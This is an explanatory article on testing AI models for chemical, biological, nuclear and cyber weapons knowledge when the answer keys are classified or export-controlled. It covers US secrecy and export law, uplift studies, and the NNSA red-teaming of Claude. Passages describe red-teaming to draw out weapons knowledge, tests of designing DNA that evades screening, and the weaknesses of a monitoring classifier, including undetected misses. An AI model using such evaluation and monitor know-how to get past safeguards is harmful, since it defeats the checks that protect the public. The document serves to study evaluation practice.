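# Testing AI for dangerous knowledge when the answers are classified or export-controlled

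## What these tests measure and why the answers are restricted

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Companies that build the most advanced models, and some government institutes, use these evaluations to find out whether a model could help someone make a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Writers often add radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and abbreviate the four types of weapon as CBRN.

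The answers to a test of weapons knowledge, unlike those to a mathematics test, may be restricted. A government may have classified them, export law may bar an engineer from showing them to a foreign colleague, or the experts who know them may consider them too dangerous to share. As a result, many of the people who write, run, grade or review these tests cannot see the correct answers.

The tests measure a model's ability, which refusals can hide. A model that refuses every question about weapons scores zero even if it could answer them all. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists "safeguard evaluations" separately in its 2024 taxonomy of biological tests. These evaluations check what a model still reveals after its developer has added protections, while many of the other tests come before that step. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026),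 refusals tended to lower the results of its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on several kinds of task, so the company took a number of scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards removed.

### What a company decides with the result

Developers use these tests to help decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes one procedure for making that decision. The company sets in advance the performance levels that would signal danger, runs the tests, adds evidence from human experts, and then judges how much risk would remain with its safeguards in place. If too much would remain, it does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down.

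The outcome is often a split release, as when Anthropic released one model in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, open to everyone, blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

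Bricman (2023) notes in *Hashmarks* that underestimating a model's danger could give bad actors a weapon, while overestimating it sacrifices beneficial uses. OpenAI's policy leans towards caution. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show that they were under it. In 2026 it announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It had placed earlier models at the lower level, "high".

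That way of deciding relies heavily on low scores for reassurance. OpenAI states that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that reaching the threshold does not show that a model has it. However, a test will also produce a low score if it leaves out the part of the subject the model is good at.

### Uplift

The Frontier Model Forum defines the three formats that evaluators mostly use. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that is easy to repeat and usually graded by a program. In a red-team exercise, people play the attacker and probe the model in open-ended conversation. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who do not.

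Only the controlled study measures uplift directly. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. In its simplest form it is a difference between two averages:

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

Uplift is measured against what a person could do without the model, so a model can give excellent instructions and still provide no uplift if a search engine would have taken that person just as far. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon in which people with a little relevant education wrote attack plans. For chemistry, this meant at least one college-level course but no finished degree. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A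 third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day, which let the researchers separate help in making a plan from help in improving one. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from graded it for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings on a par with expert instruction, yet the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans.

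### The parts of a test, and who has to see what

Every format has the same parts: a question or task, the model's reply, an answer key, a grader, a score and a threshold. Nearly all of them involve restricted material, some more than others.

In an ordinary AI exam, as Bricman describes it, crowd-workers or members of the research group write the questions. They put the whole file online, including the correct answers and, for multiple-choice questions, some wrong options. A weapons test cannot begin this way, since anyone who writes a good question must already know the field. The wording of a question can also reveal sensitive information. For example, asking why a certain step tends to fail reveals that the step matters. Whoever runs the test handles the questions, which also pass through the computers that host the model, and those usually belong to the developer.

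The model's reply may be more sensitive than the question. If the reply is correct, it puts the protected knowledge into the developer's logs, where staff who cannot recognise it may see it. A wrong reply does little or no harm, but someone who knows the right answer has to read it to confirm that it is wrong.

Protected knowledge is most concentrated in the answer key, the set of correct answers or the scoring guide that a grader uses to mark replies. Bricman observes that publishing the key to a bioterrorism test would amount to publishing an "FAQ" on the subject. The people who write and check the key need full access to it. Outside researchers often find errors in the keys of public benchmarks, but they cannot check a key that is withheld from them.

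Whether the grader needs access to the answers depends on the kind of reply. A program can mark multiple-choice letters without anyone reading them, but plans and long explanations generally need an expert. Anthropic's experts rated uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 meant rare insights that a world-leading specialist could offer. A grader can't honestly award a 4 without knowing what such a specialist knows. If that knowledge is classified, the grader must be a cleared evaluator, meaning a tester or grader with both the security clearance and the need to know required to see the answers. An uncleared grader can still judge whether a reply is coherent and agrees with the open literature, but not whether it deserves a 4.

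A score is usually the easiest part of a test to share, because a number such as 0.81 contains no information about chemistry. But a reader who has only the score must trust the questions, the answer key and the grading without being able to check them.

The threshold is the score at which a result starts to count as a warning. Anthropic set it at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. For a set of virology questions with images, the threshold was the human expert average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58. Whoever chooses 0.80 rather than 0.70 needs to understand the real task to choose well. These thresholds also feed into broader definitions of danger in company policy, which change over time. The version history of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Anthropic weighed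 all its evidence, rather than relying on any single score, and concluded that Mythos 5.1 may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but could not replace the rare specialists needed for novel ones.

### Three reasons to withhold an answer

Discussions of "secret" test material tend to run together three situations that have different remedies.

Some answers are classified, which means a government restricts them by law to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. An AI company cannot waive this restriction, so even its most senior scientist may not see the answer key without a clearance.

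Other answers are export-controlled, meaning that they contain technical information that may be unclassified but may not go to foreign countries or foreign nationals without authorisation. Two engineers on the same project may therefore have different rights to the same page, depending on their nationality and location. This rule is awkward for AI laboratories because they recruit internationally and keep their data in several countries. It might not be as awkward for a weapons plant.

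In the third situation, no law restricts the answers, but they may still pose an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information. A dozen facts may each be in a published journal, and a list that puts them in order and removes the errors may still help someone do harm. Evaluators decide for themselves how widely to share such a list, and their decisions differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of March 2025 proposes a provisional scheme based on discussions among the Forum's member companies. The scheme would make public the research question, the general method, the headline findings and a sample question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. It would limit detailed methods and full descriptions of the threat to trusted networks, and private test sets to the developers, evaluators or security officials who need them for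 a decision. The brief also warns of "attention hazards", where a report does harm merely by pointing out a promising route to misuse.

The extent of classification varies by field and is greatest for nuclear weapons. OpenAI writes that the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is extensive and classified, and that their development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It adds that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment, and it prioritises biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main internal policy, tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities, but not nuclear ones.

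Biology is close to the opposite case. Most of the relevant science was published openly, for good medical reasons, and tests are usually withheld because their contents could be dangerous. Classification of defence research and export controls on technology also apply, but to less of the subject. Laboratory success also depends a good deal on tacit skills, such as manual technique and troubleshooting, that nobody has fully written down, so an answer key covering them must come from experienced people. Chemical weapons fall somewhere between. Much of the underlying chemistry is old and published, but governments control the export of certain production technology and keep parts of their defence work classified.

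Cyber knowledge is different because it goes out of date. The details of an unpatched software flaw are dangerous today but may be nearly worthless once the vendor issues a fix and users install it. Governments classify their own tools and targets, and export rules cover some intrusion software. However, a cyber test often needs no expert to read the answers, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice system worked.

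### Coverage, prediction and agreement

Judging how any of this affects a test requires some of the measurement theory that psychologists developed for school and aptitude exams. Its central idea is construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the thing one wants to measure.

Content coverage is the share of the dangerous task that a test examines. If a driving test were not allowed to include motorways, a perfect score would not show whether the candidate could join fast traffic. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the danger as testing only an easily measurable subset. Developers sometimes admit to such gaps. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) states that its chemical and biological tests deal with knowledge and experimental design and do not cover all the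 capabilities that could help in real use.

The Amazon study's chemical and biological scenarios covered acquiring materials, production, weaponisation and use. In the nuclear scenario, participants planned acquisition, transport, a border crossing and their own protection, but not making the weapon. Gupta and colleagues explain that they modelled the transport and border stages on real cases, and they do not give secrecy as the reason for the omission. Because of that omission, readers can infer little about weapon design from the absence of confirmed nuclear uplift in the results.

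Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts success at the real task. To measure it for a driving test, researchers could follow new drivers for some years and see whether those with better marks had fewer crashes. Nobody can run an equivalent study for weapons, so evaluators rely on partial checks and harmless stand-ins, which can go wrong even when no classified material is involved. For example, one of Anthropic's tests measured whether a model could design DNA fragments that would get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic plans to drop the test because its automatic marking could reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not, and because the company had come to doubt that the results meaningfully indicated whether a design was biologically viable.

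Agreement between graders is the extent to which two people marking the same work independently give the same mark. Put two examiners in the back of the car and let them judge 100 learners, pass or fail. If they agree on 80, that sounds impressive, but two examiners tossing coins would agree on about 50. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement expected from chance. One common version is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

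which gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Bean and colleagues used a measure of this type on their own work. They had 29 experts review 445 AI benchmarks, with 46 of the papers read twice, and the average came to 0.524. That was for questions about published papers, with nothing hidden from anyone. On Mythos 5.1, two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0. A test with a single cleared grader yields no agreement figure at all. Nor does agreement guarantee accuracy, since two examiners who learned from the same faulty handbook will agree on the same mistakes.

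Some weaknesses in these tests have causes other than secrecy. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. Outside scrutiny of dangerous-capability tests is often weak for ordinary reasons too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Restricting the answers adds to these problems and rules out the usual remedy, which is to let more people examine the tests.

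*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, restates a principle from this tradition that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The driving test without motorways is decent evidence about driving in town, but it is misleading when an employer relies on it to hire a long-distance driver. For weapons and cyberattack tests, the question is therefore which conclusions a score can still support when most evaluators are not allowed to see the answers.

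## The laws and clearances that decide who may see what

Who may see an answer depends on which laws cover it. In the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, a test team may have to follow the president's rules on classified information, the Atomic Energy Act and several sets of export-control regulations. Access under secrecy law depends on whether a person has a clearance, while access under export-control law depends on citizenship or residence, so a colleague can qualify under one and not the other.

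### Classified information

The White House set the general rules for classifying information in 2009 with Executive Order 13526. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, controls, produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of the order's listed categories, which include the development, production and use of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could do to national security. The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information stays unclassified.

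The condition about government ownership affects whether a model's answers in a test are classified. Suppose a company tests its model, and the model works out from textbooks a fact that also appears in a secret defence report. On the wording of the order, the model's answer is not classified, because it did not come from the government. If the company had run the same test under contract to a government agency, the answer would count as produced for the government, and an official could classify it.

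To read classified material, a person needs a clearance (the agency's finding that they are eligible), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, according to a summary of the order on The IT Law Wiki. A physicist with a Top Secret clearance for satellite work therefore has no right to see a bioweapons answer key. Whoever holds the material must check a recipient's identity, clearance and need to know, according to a government briefing booklet hosted by The Black Vault, a document archive. In a test team, the keeper of the answer key does this. Clearances go almost exclusively to US citizens, so the many foreign researchers at AI companies, however senior, can rarely get one.

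Classified material must stay in approved rooms and on approved computers. At a government advisory meeting in March 2026, industry representatives complained that accrediting a facility took 12 to 18 months and blamed a backlog at a single accrediting organisation (Information Security Oversight Office, *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Authorising a classified computer system took 64 days on average. A pilot programme lets small contractors and universities do classified work on a service provider's systems instead of building their own facilities.

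The minutes also cover what officials call spills, when classified data reaches a computer not approved for it. The government owner of the data decides whether the contractor may clean the drive or must destroy it. An AI company may keep copies of its logs in several data centres, so it has a strong reason to keep classified questions off its ordinary systems and run cleared tests inside government facilities.

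A compilation of unclassified facts can itself be classified. Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not and that connection meets the usual standards for classification. A benchmark is a compilation of questions that experts choose because they matter, so 200 questions that look harmless individually may together show which steps in a process specialists find hard. A reviewer who approves the questions one at a time could miss this.

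### How long a clearance takes

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in 2026 that industry applicants to the Defense Department waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. The Top Secret wait included 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate the applicant and 126 to reach a decision. At that pace, an evaluator who applied on 1 January would get a Top Secret clearance at the start of September, and the developer may have replaced the model that needed testing by then.

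Official figures can make the wait for a clearance look much shorter. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, but this covers only the investigation and leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The same report shows pending investigations growing from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the quarter that ended in June.

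For tests of an AI's nuclear knowledge, the relevant clearances are usually the Energy Department's own, Q and L, which correspond roughly to Top Secret and Secret. In the 2024 fiscal year the department took 144 to 174 days to process Top Secret cases and 82 to 98 days for Secret ones, counting only the fastest 90%, ClearanceJobs reported. Those numbers may well be too low. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, and that much of what agencies reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

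An official told the March meeting that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. Moving an already cleared person to a new post within the Defense Department takes about two days. A test team in a hurry will therefore look for graders who already have clearances, and most of those people work for the government, its laboratories or its contractors.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

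Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, while ordinary government information is open until an official classifies it. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret", and it can include information that the government neither owns nor paid for. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that the Atomic Energy Act applies even to academic researchers. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work.

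Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data covers some of what an AI test produces. If a model's reply contained weapon design information that the government had not declassified, it would be Restricted Data as soon as the model generated it, and it would sit in the logs of a company where perhaps nobody has a clearance. If an uncleared physicist wrote down why the reply looked right, those notes would also be Restricted Data, and the physicist would not be cleared to read them. The physicist could not easily find out in advance what is still secret, because some of the detailed guides are themselves classified.

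Creating Restricted Data is not automatically a crime. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the country or give a foreign nation an advantage. An evaluator who locks away a model's worrying reply and calls the Energy Department has a good argument that neither state of mind applies. That argument is harder to make for a company that publishes the reply, or releases a model knowing it will give anyone the same reply. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone about to break the law.

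Lawyers can read the Act broadly or narrowly on this point. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that courts would find liability for a reply containing Restricted Data, even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. They add that a developer's own warnings could count against it. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that its models were getting closer to posing real weapons risks, and a prosecutor could cite such a statement to show "reason to believe". This would give companies an unfortunate reason to disclose less about what their tests find. On a narrower reading, a general warning about future models is weak evidence of what a company knew about a particular reply, and a reply that only repeats declassified material is not Restricted Data.

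Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model might itself be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from it and anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are public. If the model stays on the company's servers, perhaps only its outputs would be secret, because the company can block them. One could also argue that weights are not "data concerning" weapons as Congress meant the phrase in 1954, any more than a physicist's brain is. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and guidance, and they note that private conversations with officials may work for a handful of large laboratories but not for smaller developers.

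### *United States v. Progressive*

The best-known test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work and asked officials to check it for accuracy. They replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine planned to publish anyway, and the government sued. An AI company that asks the government to check an uncleared answer key runs a similar risk, because officials may tell the company that it may not circulate its own file.

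In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction, which barred a magazine from publishing an article while the case continued. The magazine had argued that any diligent person could find the information in public sources. The government answered that it could restrict even public facts if collecting them in one place created an immediate and irreparable danger. Warren concluded that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources, and that even where the facts were public, it took expertise to pick out the relevant ones and put them together.

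His reasoning about harm comes close to what AI evaluators now call uplift. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". Before ruling, he offered the parties a panel of five mediators to work through the disputed passages with both sides. The panel would have included two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives, and all five members would have needed clearances. The parties did not accept the offer.

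The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Supreme Court therefore never got to decide whether the born-secret doctrine violates the First Amendment, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

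The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. One judge applied the Act to a private writer without a clearance, found it neither vague nor overbroad as applied to the magazine, and treated publishing as a form of communicating. He decided only that a violation was likely, and his ruling does not bind other courts. Because he found non-public concepts in the article, he did not have to decide whether the government can restrict a collection made up entirely of public facts. The case therefore gives less support than Zhang and Henderson's account implies to the view that a model breaks the law by combining public sources. The author was human, so the court had no reason to ask who "communicates" a text that a machine wrote.

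### Export controls

An answer that no secrecy law covers may still be export-controlled. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most "dual-use" technology (technology with both civilian and military applications), including some laboratory equipment and intrusion software. The Energy Department's Part 810 rules cover unclassified nuclear technology and assistance to foreign nuclear programmes.

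These rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the EAR. Under its *§ 734.15 Release*, a person "releases" technology by letting a foreign person inspect it or by discussing it with them aloud or in writing. A release inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to the foreign person's country. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows a controlled answer key on a slide has exported it to the home country of each foreign colleague in the room. US citizens, green-card holders and protected persons such as refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, but tourists, students and employees on work visas do.

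The EAR and ITAR also determine a person's nationality differently. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR count every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. A researcher who was born an Iranian citizen and is now only Canadian is Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR. Whether a company needs a licence for this researcher depends on the country and the technology. Part 810 also applies to foreign nationals working in the United States. It gives general permission for some destinations but requires specific approval from the Secretary of Energy for others.

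Test teams get the most relief from the exclusion for published information. Unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. ITAR has a separate public-domain test, and Stony Brook University's *Publicly Available Information* warns that what qualifies depends on the regulation. Part 810 also excludes publicly available technology.

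The exclusion for published information lets researchers send a test dataset to foreign co-authors and journal reviewers before it appears, but only if they intend to publish it. Sharing a file within a trusted network, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests for some test material, does not make it "published" either, since the public cannot get it. Restricting access to an answer key is therefore safer than publishing it, but leaves the key under export control if it contains controlled technology. WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous subjects, was screened for export-controlled material before its release.

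The exclusion for fundamental research can free the results of open academic work from export controls, but it does not cover controlled technology that someone gives researchers to do the work, which is roughly what an answer key is.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

The Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether an American company exports anything when its AI model answers a foreign national's prompt. On one reading of the definition of release, the company releases controlled technology to a foreign person who reads it in a reply on a screen. On the other reading, the company provides a software service, and US practice had not generally treated foreign remote access to such services as an export. A reply that repeats a textbook is published information, whoever reads it. But a capable model may combine published facts into a procedure that nobody has published, and few people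 on a test team could tell such a procedure from a published one.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and controlled access to the models themselves. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied even if the person only wanted to ask a harmless question. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

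The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. For two weeks, a foreign evaluator legally needed a licence to open the model under test, whatever the test was about. A second letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for those employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives 26 June as the date of that letter and 1 July as the date international access to Fable returned.

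Commentators disagreed more about how far the department had stretched such letters than about whether it could send them. Just Security points out that the department had regularly used them for semiconductor sales to particular buyers, and calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The dispute ended in negotiation, and the status of an ordinary reply to an ordinary foreign user remained unclear.

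### One question under each rule

Suppose a test question asks why step X in some process tends to fail, and the model gives the same reason as the answer key. The team has three members, all in one American office: a US citizen with the right clearance and a need to know, a US citizen with no clearance, and a researcher on a work visa. Which of them may handle the question, the answer key or the model's reply depends on where the reason comes from.

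| Source of the reason | Question | Answer key | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open journals | All three | All three | All three |
| Classified government report | All three, if a classification reviewer finds that the wording gives nothing away | Cleared citizen only, in an approved room | Probably all three, unless the government commissioned the test or a cleared grader has confirmed the reply |
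| Restricted Data | All three, if a classification reviewer finds that the wording gives nothing away | Cleared citizen only, in an approved room | Unsettled: cleared citizen only on the literal reading of the Act |
| Unclassified but export-controlled technology | All three, if the wording contains no controlled technology | Both citizens; the visa holder if no licence is needed or the company has one | Both citizens; unsettled for the visa holder |

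Only the top row is easy, and even there the team may decide to limit access because the answer is an information hazard.

In the row for the classified report, the model's reply is only a guess until a cleared grader marks it "correct", which gives the team confirmation of a government secret. The uncleared citizen can therefore type the question and read the reply but still not be allowed to learn whether it was right.

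Export control creates a problem earlier in the process, because whoever runs the test sees the reply before anyone has judged whether it contains controlled technology. If that person is the visa holder, any release has already happened by the time a lawyer looks at the log. A cautious company would give the job to one of the citizens, so on an international team the person who built the test may not be able to run it.

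## Testing inside classified facilities and what comes back out

If only a cleared citizen in an approved room may read an answer key, a developer can bring the model to the room. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its Claude models this way. NNSA already employs people who know the answers and may discuss them with each other, but not with Anthropic's uncleared staff. This limits what the company can learn from the tests.

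### Claude in a top-secret cloud

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first reported, in November 2024, that NNSA staff had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, trying to get it to reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The pilot later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June, and was due to end in February 2025. Anthropic prepared the models for government use through Amazon Web Services, its existing cloud partner. It believed this was the first use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, in a top-secret environment.

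In a facility approved for Restricted Data, testers can ask their real questions, compare the replies with the real answers and store both where the law requires. Testing there also keeps any Restricted Data out of the company's logs.

The published accounts name the models, the dates and the agency, but give no questions, number of testers, scoring method or scores. They also do not specify whether NNSA had a "helpful-only" version of Claude, so a low score might have reflected refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. A year later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of NNSA's evaluations. To protect sensitive nuclear information, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics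 and guidance".

According to the same card, Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations itself and relies on partners for them. Anthropic therefore sees only a summary result, much as an outside reader does, and cannot check the questions or the grading. If NNSA reports low concern, Anthropic's engineers cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the testers failed to draw it out.

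More recent documentation has less on the subject. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on chemical, biological and cyber risks but none on nuclear or radiological risks. The company's formal weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the Opus 4.5 card, but now cover only the first two. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the newer card. This does not mean that NNSA has stopped testing Claude.

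### From secret findings to a usable filter

After a year of red-teaming with Anthropic, NNSA drew on its testing to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic staff without clearances could work with it. Anthropic described these steps in August 2025.

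They turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the cycle.

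FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that Anthropic had generated them, instead of taking them from real chats, to protect its users' privacy. The invented conversations let Anthropic and NNSA check the classifier without exposing users' chats or NNSA's secrets.

NNSA could give this feedback because an official can label a conversation as concerning based on what the person seems to be attempting. The official does not have to reveal whether anything in the conversation is technically correct, which could confirm a secret. The classifier's accuracy therefore does not indicate how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. NNSA's red-teaming evaluated Claude's capabilities, but Anthropic has published figures only for the classifier, which is a safeguard.

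### How much 300 prompts can show

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms on the benign ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* pointed out that it therefore passed 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, which is the source of the widely reported "96% accuracy".

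Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were harmful, but its three percentages imply the answer. If p is the harmful share, then

0.948 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 0.962

so p = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 0.73. In a set of 300, that makes roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and 80 benign ones.

The overall accuracy depends heavily on this mix. The same classifier would score 97.4% if half the prompts were harmful and 99.9% if only 1% were. In the 1% case, a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. The two error rates are the useful figures, though both are less certain than they look.

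A score of 94.8% on the 220 harmful prompts is consistent with a true detection rate of about 91% to 97%, if the prompts are a fair sample of what people would really ask.

The zero false positives are harder to interpret. By the rule of three, if a test produces no errors in n tries, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 80 benign prompts, that limit is 3.75%, so the test could not rule out a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 30.

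Whether that matters depends on how rare real misuse is. As an invented example, suppose the classifier screens a million conversations, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. It would catch about 95 of those at the reported detection rate. The table shows how many harmless conversations it would also flag.

| True false-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
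|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 37,500 | about 1 in 400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

Anthropic's test cannot distinguish between these rows. It would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%.

These margins are also valid only if each prompt is an independent piece of evidence. Anthropic generated its prompts from a smaller set of NNSA examples, so many of them may be variations on the same few ideas, and 300 variations provide less evidence than 300 unrelated questions. Axios also reported that the company used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, and Anthropic described repeated rounds of correction. If the published figures come from prompts that had already guided those corrections, they overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic has not said whether it kept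 a fresh set of prompts for the final test.

Anthropic concluded from the zero false positives that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. It then ran the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, where it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic reported this itself and acknowledged that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial ones rarely capture. It still judged that the classifier worked well overall.

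Reviewing flagged conversations reveals false alarms but not missed cases, because nobody has a reason to open a conversation that the classifier passed. Anthropic's evidence on missed cases is an anecdote in which the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts from members of the company's own red team, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no count, and people testing a system with obviously bad requests are easier to catch than someone trying to stay unnoticed. For a better estimate, experts would need to read a random sample of the conversations the classifier had let through. With misuse as rare as in the example above, that sample would have to be enormous to contain even one missed case.

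### Whether there is anything to guard

For the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Gault (2025) asked Heidy Khlaaf about the project. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and has a background in nuclear safety. In the passage the institute republished, she describes Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

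Her premise is plausible, since Anthropic trains Claude largely on public material and no weapons laboratory would knowingly hand over classified files. Her conclusion follows less clearly. John Aristotle Phillips drew his paper design from public sources, and the judge in the *Progressive* case saw finding and connecting the right public facts as a skill. A model might acquire that skill without seeing a secret. Anthropic is also looking to the future. It argues that developers need to keep a close eye on dangerous knowledge as models become more capable, and building a filter before it is needed has little downside.

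A classifier can also identify users worth noticing, such as someone who spends a week asking Claude how to build a bomb, even if every answer was wrong. Khlaaf's argument does not address this use. Her charge of theatre is stronger when applied to the publicity. A reader who hears that a nuclear agency helped make a 96% accurate tool may easily conclude that experts have found Claude to be 96% safe, which nothing in the published figures supports.

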